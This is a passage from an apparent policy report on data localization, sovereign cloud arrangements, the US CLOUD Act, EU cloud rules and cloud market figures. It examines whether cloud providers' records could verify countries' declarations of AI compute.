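The most careful estimate of the economic effects is the OECD and WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025). The researchers surveyed businesses in 2022, estimated how data rules affect trade costs, and fed the results into a model of the world economy. The 85 firms that completed the survey expected local-storage requirements to raise their data-management costs by 16% on average, and by about 55% if data transfers were also banned. Around 30% of the firms said they did not know.

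| Change in policy | World GDP | World exports |
|---|---|---|
| All countries repeal their localization measures | +0.18% | +0.26% |
| All countries require local storage but allow transfers | Down less than 0.1% | Not given in the summary |
| All countries also ban transfers in finance, telecoms and computing services | −0.5% | Down nearly 1% |
| All countries ban transfers in every sector | −4.5% | −8.5% |

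The small effects in the first row suggest that existing laws do limited damage worldwide, although poor countries could gain more than 1% of GDP from repealing them. The pattern is more credible than the exact numbers because the cost estimates come from a small survey of firms with an interest in the answer. The model also uses data from 2017, before most companies used generative AI, and its results are for whole economies, so they do not measure the effect on cloud services.

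Evidence closer to the cloud industry is weaker. Project DisCo, a technology trade association's blog, reports that American exports of information and communications services grew by 13% to the EU between 2020 and 2023, compared with 18% to Asia and the Pacific. It attributes the gap to European rules on digital sovereignty. But exports grew faster to Asia and the Pacific even though China, Indonesia and Vietnam all have strict localization laws. Exchange rates and economic growth could explain the difference just as well.

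Export figures are also a poor measure of the most common response to these laws, which is to move computing to a local data center run by the same foreign company. If a Canadian bank moves from an Amazon data center in Virginia to one in Montreal, American cloud exports may fall while Amazon's Canadian subsidiary sells more. The bank is still Amazon's customer and still appears in its billing records, so a drop in cloud exports is poor evidence that foreign operators are losing business.

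### Do the laws achieve their aims?

Governments' reasons for localization include privacy, national security and the growth of domestic industry. The most convincing reason is that regulators need to see the records of the companies they supervise, and a foreign court or government could block access. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) write in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that the broader idea that states should control data crossing their borders goes back to a 2010 Chinese government paper. They warn that companies now sell "sovereignty" as a product and may define it to suit themselves.

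Denmark's change of law suggests that guaranteed access to data is usually enough for regulators. Storing data locally can also make it less safe. Ukraine relaxed its localization rules shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, which allowed it to move government data to clouds abroad. The Iranian attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centers in 2026 also showed that data stored in a country is vulnerable to attacks there. Del Giovane and colleagues add that localization makes it harder for cloud companies to share information about cyberattacks across borders.

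Localization also does little to keep data from a foreign government that has authority over the operator. The US CLOUD Act applies to data an American company stores in Jakarta or Paris, though the company can ask a court to change or cancel an order that conflicts with certain foreign laws. A government worried about American warrants therefore has a reason to restrict who operates the cloud as well as where data is stored.

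In a memo dated November 23, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the CLOUD Act by December 19, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026). Rubio argued that governments were using these objections to justify policies that could put American companies at a disadvantage. The memo named a French security certification, a proposed EU cloud law and debates in Malaysia. Indonesia had already promised Washington in July 2025 to give companies certainty that they could send personal data to the United States.

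Trade agreements also limit localization. Del Giovane and colleagues counted 27 agreements, involving 32 countries, that had provisions against it by 2022. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids its members to make companies use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business. The Trans-Pacific agreement known as CPTPP has a similar ban but allows exceptions for legitimate public policy aims. RCEP, which includes China and most of Southeast Asia, lets each country decide what its essential security requires, and other members cannot dispute that decision. RCEP also excludes its e-commerce chapter from dispute settlement, so it is unlikely to stop a government determined to require localization.

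President Trump has threatened a tax that could make localization laws harder for American companies to obey. On November 20, 2026, he said that companies building data centers abroad would face a "tremendous tax" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no details and admitted that he had not discussed the idea with officials, so the tax may never be imposed. If it stopped Amazon from adding accelerators in Jakarta, a bank that had to process its data in Indonesia might have to rent from an Indonesian company. Amazon would then lose the customer and no longer hold its records.

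## Sovereign cloud services and what the provider still sees

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service whose seller promises to keep it under the legal or operational control of the customer's own country. American hyperscalers sell many of these services, often to customers who want protection from the American government. Most of the promises cover where data stays, who can read it and who could cut off the customer's access to it. A provider report instead needs to show which country's customers used which chips and for how long. Some sovereign services leave that information with the American company and others move it to a local firm, so the word "sovereign" is a poor guide to the share of computing use that the American company can see.

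### Five arrangements

The table compares what a foreign cloud company would normally know about one customer under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Customer's identity | Bill | Number of accelerators | Hours used | Kind of workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary local region | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roughly, from the chips and services chosen |
| Separate subsidiary (AWS European Sovereign Cloud) | Yes, inside the EU | Yes, inside the EU | Yes, inside the EU | Yes, inside the EU | Roughly, inside the EU |
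| Local partner (S3NS, Bleu, Delos Cloud) | Not routinely | No | Probably the site's total, but not each customer's | No | Only if the partner shares it when asking for help |
| Disconnected installation | Usually, as the buyer | The contract price | At delivery, if it supplied the hardware | No | No |
| Domestic provider | No | No | No | No | No |

Documents from Google and from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, support most of the first three rows. Bleu and Delos Cloud, Microsoft's partners, are grouped with S3NS, Google's partner, on the assumption that they handle billing the same way. The row on disconnected installations is an inference from how such systems work.

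In an ordinary cloud region, billing through a local subsidiary changes little about what the provider sees. Google bills French customers through Google Cloud France SARL, but Google still runs the machines and knows which chips each account has and for how long.

Many sovereign products only add software controls to such a region. S3NS, a French company controlled by the defense and technology group Thales, sells one that encrypts data and restricts its location, but customers still work through Google's own console, according to Google Cloud's *France Data Boundary by S3NS*. Google therefore keeps the usage records. S3NS also sells PREMI3NS, which takes those records away from Google, so who holds a customer's records depends on which S3NS product it uses.

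### Amazon's European subsidiary

Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026, as part of a €7.8 billion investment, according to InfoQ's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026). Its accounts, identity system and billing system are separate from the rest of AWS, so existing AWS customers have to open a new account to use it. AWS's *Design approach*, written before the launch, explains that newly created German companies run the service, with staff who live in the EU.

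The usage records stay within the Amazon group, even if employees in Seattle cannot open them. Customers in the EU sign their contracts with AWS's Luxembourg subsidiary, and the labels, permissions and configurations they create remain in the EU. Some operational data, such as internal system metrics, may leave the EU for purposes including capacity management. Amazon's planners abroad could therefore learn how full the machines are, though not necessarily who is using them. Someone in Germany or Luxembourg would have to compile any count of accelerator-hours by customer country.

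The service is European rather than national, so the customer's country determines how the compute is counted. A German customer's compute falls in cell B (foreign operator, home soil), while a French customer's falls in cell A because the chips are in Germany.

### Google's technology under a French operator

PREMI3NS runs on a separate copy of Google's cloud in France. According to Google Cloud, the partner bills customers on a system unconnected to Google's, and their consumption does not appear in Google's console. The partner also reviews and approves everything that crosses between the two clouds. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* adds that S3NS quarantines Google's software updates before installing them.

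Beckett (2026), who worked on the project as an engineer at Google until 2026, describes it in *Sovereignty as an SRE problem*. S3NS staff run daily operations with limited, supervised help from Google, and the service can continue for up to 12 months if the link to Google breaks. Google still supplies the software and makes deep changes to it.

Google probably knows how many accelerators are at the site. According to *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026), PREMI3NS uses dedicated Google infrastructure, and S3NS updates its 18-month plan for new services in coordination with Google's product planning. If S3NS pays Google a fee based on usage, Google would also need some measure of total usage, but not customers' names.

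Google and S3NS do share some measurements. Beckett explains that both companies need the same figures, calculated in the same way, to judge whether each is meeting its obligations. The figures measure the service's performance rather than each customer's usage, but sharing them shows that a local operator and a foreign supplier can agree on definitions and pass numbers across the boundary. An agreement could add total accelerator-hours by customer state to the shared figures.

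Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini, sells Microsoft's cloud in France. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, offers Microsoft technology to Germany's public sector. In all three cases the local company is the operator, so a domestic customer's compute is in cell D (home operator, home soil). If a French ministry moves from Google's Paris region to S3NS, its work no longer appears in Google's billing records, even though the work still runs on Google's software in France.

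S3NS already has some customers outside France. For a Belgian customer, unlike a French one, S3NS is a foreign operator running its service abroad. A provider report on that customer would have to come from S3NS rather than Google.

### Disconnected machines and domestic clouds

A disconnected, or "air-gapped", installation has no link to the provider's wider cloud and sometimes none to the internet. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell such installations, mainly for defense and intelligence work. The Malaysian company DNeX runs Google's system, and Amazon has built infrastructure for British intelligence agencies. Stanford HAI did not map these installations because governments and companies disclose little about them, and it questions how isolated some are.

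The seller knows who bought the system and, if it supplied the machines, how large the system was on delivery. It may therefore know more about who its customer is than Google knows about S3NS's customers. But once the system is running, the seller cannot see how much the customer uses it unless the license requires a usage report.

Installing machines on the customer's premises doesn't have this effect by itself, since Oracle still monitors its Dedicated Regions in Abu Dhabi.

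A delivery record can still help check how many chips a state declares. Suppose an American company delivers a disconnected cluster with 1,000 H100s. If the state declares only 500 chips there, the delivery record contradicts it. But if the state declares all 1,000 and reports one million accelerator-hours of use in a year, the record can't confirm or refute that figure, because the cluster could have supplied anything up to 8.76 million.

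When local customers use a domestic provider, such as STACKIT in Germany or Scaleway in France, no foreign cloud company holds any record of them, though STACKIT and Scaleway have records of their foreign customers.

### Encryption hides content but not quantity

In an ordinary cloud, the provider may store both the encrypted data and the key that makes it readable. Sovereign services often let customers keep the key in a device outside the provider's cloud. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud works this way, and customers can withdraw access at any time, after which Microsoft cannot read the data it stores.

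Customer-held keys protect stored data, but a normal processor must decrypt data to work on it, so the data is readable in the memory of the provider's machine during a job. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the operator's software cannot read. Before releasing the key, the customer requests a signed statement from the chip of what software it is running and checks the signature, a step called attestation. Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing, so customers can use the technique for AI work as well as for ordinary computing.

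AWS uses a related design called Nitro, which gives AWS employees no mechanism for reading data on a customer's virtual machine. The British security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

None of these methods hides how much computing a customer buys. The operator still has to assign chips to an account, power them and count the hours for the invoice. If the medical-imaging company in São Paulo had encrypted every scan and run its job with confidential computing, the invoice would still have listed 1,000 H100s for 720 hours. The operator would know less about the kind of work. It could try to guess from power draw and network traffic whether the chips were training one large model together or answering separate requests, but counting compute by country does not require that information.

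The way an operator sells chips can distort the count more than encryption does. S3NS rents H100s only in groups of eight, so a customer that needs one for 30 days has to book 5,760 accelerator-hours to use 720. Alice & Bob, a French quantum-computing company that uses S3NS, has asked for smaller allocations and more detailed billing. Bookings would overstate how much computing such customers do.

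### What the CLOUD Act can compel

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether an American warrant covered emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The act settled the question in the government's favor by requiring cloud companies to hand over anything in their "possession, custody, or control".

The duty covers records about a customer as well as the customer's data. Investigators generally need a warrant for content, which requires a judge to find probable cause. They can get a customer's name, payment method, length of service and type of service with a subpoena, which is easier to get. Other account records usually require a court order, which has a standard between those two. So much of the information that would identify a cloud customer in a provider report is among the easiest for American investigators to obtain, and encryption does not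 protect it.

But because each demand must be part of an investigation, the US government still cannot use the act to compile a national total. The 1986 law that the act amended also bars cloud companies, with some exceptions, from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. The sponsors of the Cloud Security Act probably want to remove this restriction.

AWS tells its European customers that EU-based staff bound by EU law would help review any request for restricted data. It says it would try to redirect the request to the customer, and would use all legally valid means to challenge one that conflicted with EU law. AWS also reports that since July 2020, no request has led it to give the US government business or government content stored outside the United States.

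Critics reply that the parent company is still American. European.cloud (2026) points out that Amazon.com, Inc. wholly owns the German holding company and concludes that the CLOUD Act applies to it. It adds that, in the worst case, the service would be "starved" of updates and support rather than switched off. Stanford HAI reads promises by Microsoft and AWS to contest orders and compensate customers as at least an implicit admission that American authorities could still reach the data. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

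The critics have the better legal argument, because promising to challenge an order does not give a provider the right to refuse it. AWS's record suggests that such disclosures are rare, but its statistic covers only content, not the account and billing records that matter for counting compute.

S3NS has a stronger defense against American requests for data. Its managers say they would reject such a request, and that Google has no technical way to reach the data by itself. Google is thought to own only about 20% of the company, so a US court would have trouble treating S3NS's records as Google's. But this separation also means that Google has no customer records to put in a provider report. S3NS could report total usage itself without revealing any customer's data. For French customers, however, its report would be weaker evidence than one from abroad, because a French company would be helping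 to check France's declaration.

### How much compute these services hold

Companies publish very little about the size of their sovereign clouds. AWS has not said how many accelerators its German site holds. If it spent its whole €7.8 billion budget on AI at €45,000 per accelerator, the middle of the estimate for a European gigafactory, it could install about 173,000. The real number will be far lower, because the budget runs to 2040 and also covers ordinary servers and services.

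S3NS offers H100s but does not disclose how many it has. Alice & Bob had moved four of its roughly 15 internal services to S3NS by March 2026 and planned to finish by early 2027. Thales is also preparing a German region on the same model. The region is available for testing, with a general release expected by the end of 2026, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Thales announces strategic partnership with Google Cloud*.

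When SAP and OpenAI announced a service for Germany's public sector in September 2025, SAP said it planned to expand Delos Cloud to 4,000 GPUs for AI. Two months later, Deutsche Telekom, which runs its own cloud on Nvidia chips in Munich, announced up to 10,000 GPUs. Both figures are planned capacity, but they suggest that locally operated clouds could soon hold as much AI compute as a medium-sized public supercomputing program.

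The Stanford HAI brief, published in July 2026, surveyed the main sovereignty programs of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, along with a selection of smaller companies. It included only products that sellers market as sovereign and relied mostly on the sellers' announcements. By June 2026 it had found Nvidia "AI factories", which are complete AI data center systems, in 25 countries. It also found 18 projects under OpenAI for Countries, about half of them connected to Stargate.

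AI factories illustrate the brief's finding that sovereign products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the American companies. A country that buys one may gain control over operations but find it expensive to switch to AMD or Intel chips later, since developers would have to rewrite much of their code. The smaller companies also rely on foreign chips, models or cloud partners. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS have all funded Stanford HAI, and one of the brief's authors consults for Google. The brief's advice that governments accept some dependence suits these companies' business, though its finding about sovereign products hardly flatters them.

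A country can become more dependent on American technology even as its computing becomes harder for American providers to track. When a national telecom company such as Ecuador's Telconet runs an Nvidia AI factory, the country still depends on Nvidia for chips and software, but Nvidia does not bill each user by the hour. An agreement that relied on provider reports would therefore miss that compute.

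### French certification and the Commission's tender

European rules increasingly affect which of these arrangements a public customer can choose. The strictest established set of rules is SecNumCloud, a security qualification awarded by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Version 3.2 has 276 requirements, including protection against foreign laws. Non-EU companies may hold no more than 24% of a qualified provider's capital or voting rights individually, and no more than 39% together, according to Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress*.

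These limits rule out the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon owns outright, but they allow Google to supply S3NS. The qualification thus pushes American companies toward local partners, and that change takes billing records away from the American companies. S3NS obtained the qualification for its PREMI3NS service on December 17, 2025. Stanford HAI describes Bleu as still seeking qualification in July 2026, but it says the same of S3NS, so its information may be out of date.

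The 2024 French law on the most sensitive state data gives state bodies a reason to choose a qualified provider. Private companies also want qualified providers. Thales says health insurers rely on SecNumCloud to reassure their members and the authorities. A planned EU-wide cloud certification, EUCS, was still unresolved in March 2026, partly because governments had not agreed whether it should include similar protection against foreign laws.

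The European Commission used different criteria for its own purchases. In *The Commission moves forward on cloud sovereignty* (2025), it introduced a framework with eight objectives, including strategic, legal and operational ones. In April 2026 the Commission chose four groups to supply EU institutions with up to €180 million of cloud services over six years, according to its *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026).

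STACKIT and Scaleway won places on their own. Post Telecom of Luxembourg won with CleverCloud and OVHcloud, and the Belgian company Proximus won with S3NS, Clarence and the French AI developer Mistral, according to Help Net Security's *EU pushes for stronger cloud sovereignty, awards €180 million to four providers*.

The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) observes that the choice of Proximus suggests American technology can count as sovereign if a European company controls how it runs. Webhosting.today's *The EU Just Defined What Sovereign Cloud Means* (2026) says SEAL-3, one of the framework's higher grades, requires a supply chain independent of non-EU companies. That requirement is hard to reconcile with Google's role in S3NS, unless the EU interprets independence loosely or the Proximus group won with a lower grade.

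The contract is worth at most €30 million a year, which is too little to change any country's shares much. If the institutions spent all of it on accelerators at €3 an hour, they could keep about 1,140 running continuously, but they will probably spend much of it on ordinary computing and storage.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed a much broader law, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would define four "assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the conditions for these levels. The last column of the table is an inference from these conditions, since no auditor has applied the levels yet.

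| Level | American ownership | American software | Arrangements likely to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed if the provider is established in the EU | Allowed | Ordinary local regions that keep customer data in the EU |
| 2 | Allowed if the parent cannot reach the data or disrupt the service | Allowed with safeguards | Possibly the AWS European Sovereign Cloud |
| 3 | No non-EU control, unless the Commission approves the country | Allowed with code audits and a migration plan | Possibly S3NS, Bleu and Delos Cloud |
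| 4 | No non-EU control | Not if an American company controls its development | Domestic providers with European or open-source software |

Level 3 also requires technical support to come from EU residents and from companies free of non-EU control, which could limit the help that partner-run clouds receive, such as Google's support for S3NS. The criteria don't cover hardware at any level, so a provider could reach level 4 with Nvidia chips.

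In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) estimates that level 1, the lowest level, would cover about 70% of public-sector activities, and expects the law to preserve the status quo. The strictest level, which includes defense, would cover roughly 1%, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. If these estimates are right, American companies could keep most of their public-sector customers in Europe and those customers' billing records.

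American industry nevertheless objects. Peters (2026) wrote *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* for a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. Members of the European Parliament want the law to give Europe more control over essential technology, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The law was still a proposal on November 18, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), so its levels may change.

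One provision could make provider reports harder to collect even when the American company keeps the customer. The proposal counts metadata and telemetry, the data a service records about its own use, as customer data. The guidance for auditors lists, for example, who used the service, when, and for which functions. At levels 1 to 3, all of this data must stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. At level 4, the rule covers only data that a risk assessment identifies as sensitive, but the public body cannot waive it.

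AWS could therefore keep a German ministry's usage records in Frankfurt but could not send them to an authority in Washington. The proposal leaves unclear whether the same limit applies to national totals that don't identify customers. An EU authority could collect the records and release only totals, though other governments might doubt an EU body's figures on its own member states.

For now, these limits would apply only to services for public bodies. A private AI developer in Berlin could still rent from any American region, and AWS could report the developer's usage if another law required it. But the Commission could later require companies in certain essential sectors, including energy, banking and health, to assess their cloud providers similarly, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). If banks and hospitals then moved to partner-run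 clouds, American companies would lose the usage records of some of Europe's largest private users of computing, even where they still supplied the software.

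## Foreign demand for American cloud capacity

Published figures show little sign that sovereign-compute policies are driving customers away from American cloud companies. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon have each increased their foreign revenue by more than a quarter in two years, and European cloud companies had not regained any of their home market by mid-2025. The share of the world cloud market outside the United States has probably shrunk slightly, but only because American spending is growing even faster. None of these figures isolates the AI compute that foreigners rent, so they are only a rough test of whether foreign demand has declined.

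### A market that doubled in two years

Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure rose from $68 billion in the third quarter of 2023 to $107 billion two years later, according to *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm that estimates cloud companies' revenue. Spending reached $143 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the firm's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion* (2026), and $168 billion in the third quarter, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

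| Quarter | Worldwide spending | Growth on the year | Growth in the United States | Share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | About $84 billion | About 23% | 23% | 62% |
| Q3 2025 | $107 billion | 28% | 28% | 63% |
| Q1 2026 | $129 billion | 35% | 37% | 63% |
| Q2 2026 | $143 billion | 43% | 49% | 63% |
| Q3 2026 | $168 billion | 55% | – | 61% |

Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Annual Revenue Run Rate Topped Half a Trillion Dollars* (2026) provides the figures for early 2026, and the group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* provides the American growth rate for 2024.

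The three largest companies held 63% of the $143 billion cloud market in the second quarter of 2026, with shares of 28%, 20% and 15%. Some reports give 67%, and *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) applies that figure to the whole market. But Synergy gives 67% only for public cloud services, which exclude private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer.

Their combined share then fell to 61% in the third quarter, two points lower than a year before, but its dollar value rose from about $67 billion to about $102 billion.

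The companies that gained market share were mostly American too. Haranas lists SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, at 3% of the market, and Anthropic at 2%. Neither had been in the top ten before. American companies with at least 2% each, including Oracle, CoreWeave and Salesforce, together hold 74% of the market. Alibaba, at 4%, is the only foreign company with at least 2%.

An authority that collected records only from Amazon, Microsoft and Google would miss the newcomers, which supply a growing part of what foreigners rent from American companies. Adding the newcomers' revenue to that of the larger companies may also count some chips twice. Anthropic rents much of its compute from other cloud companies and sells access to the models that run on it, so part of what a customer pays Anthropic can appear again in Amazon's revenue.

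These totals cover storage and ordinary servers as well as accelerators. AI is the fastest-growing part, and Synergy estimates that services specific to generative AI were growing at 165% a year in mid-2026. The totals also include American customers, who make up a large part of the market.

### How an American boom shrinks the foreign part

Synergy put the United States at 44% of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews. If the share was about the same in the second quarter, customers in the United States spent $63 billion that quarter and customers elsewhere spent $80 billion. The growth rates in the table imply that the amounts a year earlier were about $42 billion and $58 billion. Spending outside the United States therefore grew by nearly 40%, but its share of the world total fell from about 58% to 56%.

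This division is approximate. Ireland is among the fastest-growing markets in every recent Synergy release, although it has little more than five million people. Many American companies have data centers and European headquarters there, so some of the spending credited to Ireland probably comes from customers elsewhere.

A few very large American customers can lower the foreign share of a cloud company's revenue even if every foreign customer stays. In mid-2026 Amazon said that its cloud division's AI business had passed $25 billion a year and was more than doubling annually. The same statement, *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*, mentions multi-year commitments from two American customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, to use several gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips.

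Suppose a cloud company has $100 billion of revenue. Its foreign customers and its ordinary American customers both increase their spending by 20%, while American AI developers quadruple theirs:

| Customers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign | $45 billion | $54 billion |
| American AI developers | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Other American | $45 billion | $54 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | $148 billion |
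| Foreign part of revenue | 45% | 36% |

The foreign share falls by nine percentage points, even though no foreign customer has left and foreign demand has grown as fast as ordinary American demand. Without the AI developers, the foreign share would be 50% in both years.

The fall also wouldn't affect a check on a state's declaration, because American AI developers' spending isn't part of any other state's total. The share of Amazon's revenue that comes from Germany could halve while Amazon still ran the same share of Germany's compute.

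The American boom could reduce what foreigners rent. An Indian company that rents accelerators to run its own model, for example, might pay Anthropic for access to Claude instead. The compute would then count as American, as it does when Microsoft runs Copilot in Japan. India's recorded compute would fall even though no Indian data center had replaced the rental and Indians were using as much AI as before. Some of the spending by American AI developers therefore indirectly reflects foreign demand, but their suppliers' accounts don't show how much.

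### Europe's cloud companies in their home market

European companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed at around 15% since, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 70% in 2025, and smaller American and Asian companies had the remaining 15% or so.

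European companies lost share of the European cloud market between 2017 and 2024 because their revenue there more than tripled while the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest of them, had 2% each. American cloud companies were investing about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, more than the roughly €9 billion that all the European companies together earned from the market in the whole of 2024.

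The debate about dependence on American technology became much sharper in 2025, after President Trump returned to office. heise's *European cloud market grows* concludes from Synergy's data that the debate did not appear to have changed market shares. But those data end in the first half of 2025, which is too early to detect most of the effect. A government that decided that spring to change providers would have needed time to run a tender and move its systems.

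A European Commission text published in June 2026 says that European companies' share was 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since, while the three largest American companies hold more than 70%, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026). These figures match Synergy's so closely that the Commission probably took them from Synergy, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

A small change in European companies' share of the European cloud market would be hard to detect, because revisions alone can move Synergy's figures by two points. TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players* reported an earlier Synergy count in which the share had fallen from 27% in 2017 to 13%. Synergy later put the 2017 share at 29%. An increase from 15% to 17% would therefore not prove that customers were leaving American companies.

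The 15% share also needs adjusting before it can measure who runs a particular country's compute. OVHcloud, a French company, is a foreign operator in Germany, but its sales to German customers count as European. Domestic companies' average share of their own national markets must therefore be lower than 15%. However, Synergy counts only services that cloud companies sell, which leaves out machines that organizations run for themselves, such as a bank's own cluster or a public supercomputer with free access. National programs increase this part of a country's compute most directly.

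Comparable figures for other regions are scarce. Synergy's releases for the first half of 2026 list India, Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia among the fastest-growing markets, but they don't divide Asian spending between local and American companies. Six large cloud companies, five of them American, increased their number of cloud regions by 7% in 2025, almost double the pace of 2024, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026). Mexico and Indonesia each gained two. American companies evidently still expect customers there, though local companies could be growing faster.

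### What the companies' accounts divide

Cloud companies' annual reports divide revenue between the United States and other countries, which gives only an indirect measure of foreign demand for their computing capacity. Over the latest two years, foreign revenue rose by between 27% and 34% at Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, but its share of each company's revenue barely changed.

| Company and period | Foreign revenue | Foreign part of revenue | How the company assigns revenue to a country | What else the total includes |
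|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $120 billion to $161 billion | 49.1% to 48.5% | Customer's location, with exceptions | Office software, Windows, games, LinkedIn |
| Alphabet, 2023 to 2025 | $161 billion to $209 billion | 52.4% to 51.8% | Customer's address | Mostly advertising |
| Amazon, 2023 to 2025 | $179 billion to $227 billion | 31.2% to 31.7% | Online store or, for cloud services, the Amazon company that makes the sale | Mostly retail |

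Microsoft's report comes closest to providing the data needed for a test, because it classifies revenue by customer location and much of that revenue comes from cloud services. Server products and cloud services brought in $129 billion in the year to June 2026, or 39% of the total. But Microsoft does not break this revenue down by country. It also counts billings to computer makers and some multinationals as American, because it considers finding out where the revenue originated impracticable. A European multinational's cloud bill could therefore appear as American revenue.

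Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 73% of its 2025 revenue from advertising and only about 15% from Google Cloud. If a French retailer stopped renting accelerators and spent the same money on advertisements, Alphabet's foreign revenue would not change. Even a geographic split of Google Cloud revenue would not isolate AI compute. The segment combines rented accelerators with cybersecurity, data analysis and office software, according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*.

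Amazon reports $129 billion of cloud revenue for 2025, up from $91 billion in 2023, but doesn't break it down by country. It does break down company-wide revenue by country, but assigns cloud sales according to where the selling company is located, according to Amazon's *Segment Information*. If a German bank signs with Amazon's Luxembourg subsidiary, the revenue could appear under "rest of world" instead of Germany, which has its own line.

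Oracle would be an especially useful case because it runs many of the new AI data centers. Its cloud revenue was $11.6 billion in the quarter it reported in September 2026, up 62% from a year earlier, according to Haranas. But its geographic revenue figures combine cloud services with databases, business software and support contracts, which it has sold worldwide for decades.

Microsoft would report a payment from the medical-imaging company in São Paulo under "other countries". Alphabet would report it under the Americas outside the United States, and Amazon would assign it to whichever subsidiary made the sale. None of the reports would show that the payment was for 1,000 H100s or that the chips were in the Netherlands.

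The companies also report where they hold their buildings and equipment. At the end of 2025, Amazon had $121 billion of property and leases outside the United States, up from $81 billion two years earlier, though this includes warehouses. Alphabet's foreign assets grew by 46% to $66 billion during 2025, slightly faster than its American assets, according to its *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* (2026). Microsoft's foreign assets grew by 52% in two years, to $175 billion.

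Companies that expected to lose many foreign customers soon would be unlikely to make these investments. But foreigners may not use all the new capacity, because American AI developers also rent chips abroad. Microsoft's figures also assign each asset to the country of the subsidiary that controls it, which may not be the country where the asset is located.

### Exports and sales by foreign subsidiaries

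The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) records foreign cloud sales in two sets of tables. One covers exports, which are sales by businesses in the United States to customers abroad, and has a line for cloud computing and data storage. The other covers services that American companies sell through their majority-owned subsidiaries in other countries.

A German manufacturer that rents accelerators in Virginia from an American company would normally add to exports. If it rents them from the same company's German subsidiary in Frankfurt, both parties are in Germany, so the sale is not an American export. BEA counts it as a sale by a foreign affiliate. The difference comes from which subsidiary makes the sale, so the location of the chips can be misleading:

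| Location of the chips | Seller | How BEA would record the manufacturer's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | American parent | Export |
| Virginia | Luxembourg subsidiary | Affiliate sale |
| Frankfurt | German subsidiary | Affiliate sale |
| Frankfurt | American parent | Export |

Payments within the company can also lead to double counting. Suppose the manufacturer pays the Luxembourg subsidiary $1 million for machines in Virginia, and the subsidiary pays its American parent $700,000 to use them. BEA could record $1 million as an affiliate sale and $700,000 as an export. An analyst who added the two would get $1.7 million for a rental that cost the customer $1 million.

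Across all services, American companies sell roughly twice as much through foreign affiliates as the United States exports. Cloud export figures therefore probably omit much of what foreigners buy from American cloud companies, and they could fall just because the companies moved contracts to foreign subsidiaries.

The affiliate statistics are also an imperfect measure of AI compute. BEA groups sales by the subsidiary's main industry, so a category such as data processing and hosting includes many services that use no accelerators. BEA also withholds figures that would reveal one company's business, which limits the detail available for an industry with so few large sellers. Neither set of tables distinguishes H100 use from ordinary server use.

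### Customers who have left

The best-documented European departures from American suppliers involve office software. In 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email system to open-source software. The International Criminal Court, which has about 1,800 workstations, decided that year to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a German open-source package. An executive at T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT services company, said the court's temporary loss of access to Microsoft services was one reason European customers were concerned, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Microsoft has denied that it stopped serving the court.

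These moves matter politically but have almost no effect on the count of AI compute, because email and word processing need few accelerators. A ministry can stop using Microsoft's office software and still rent GPUs from Amazon.

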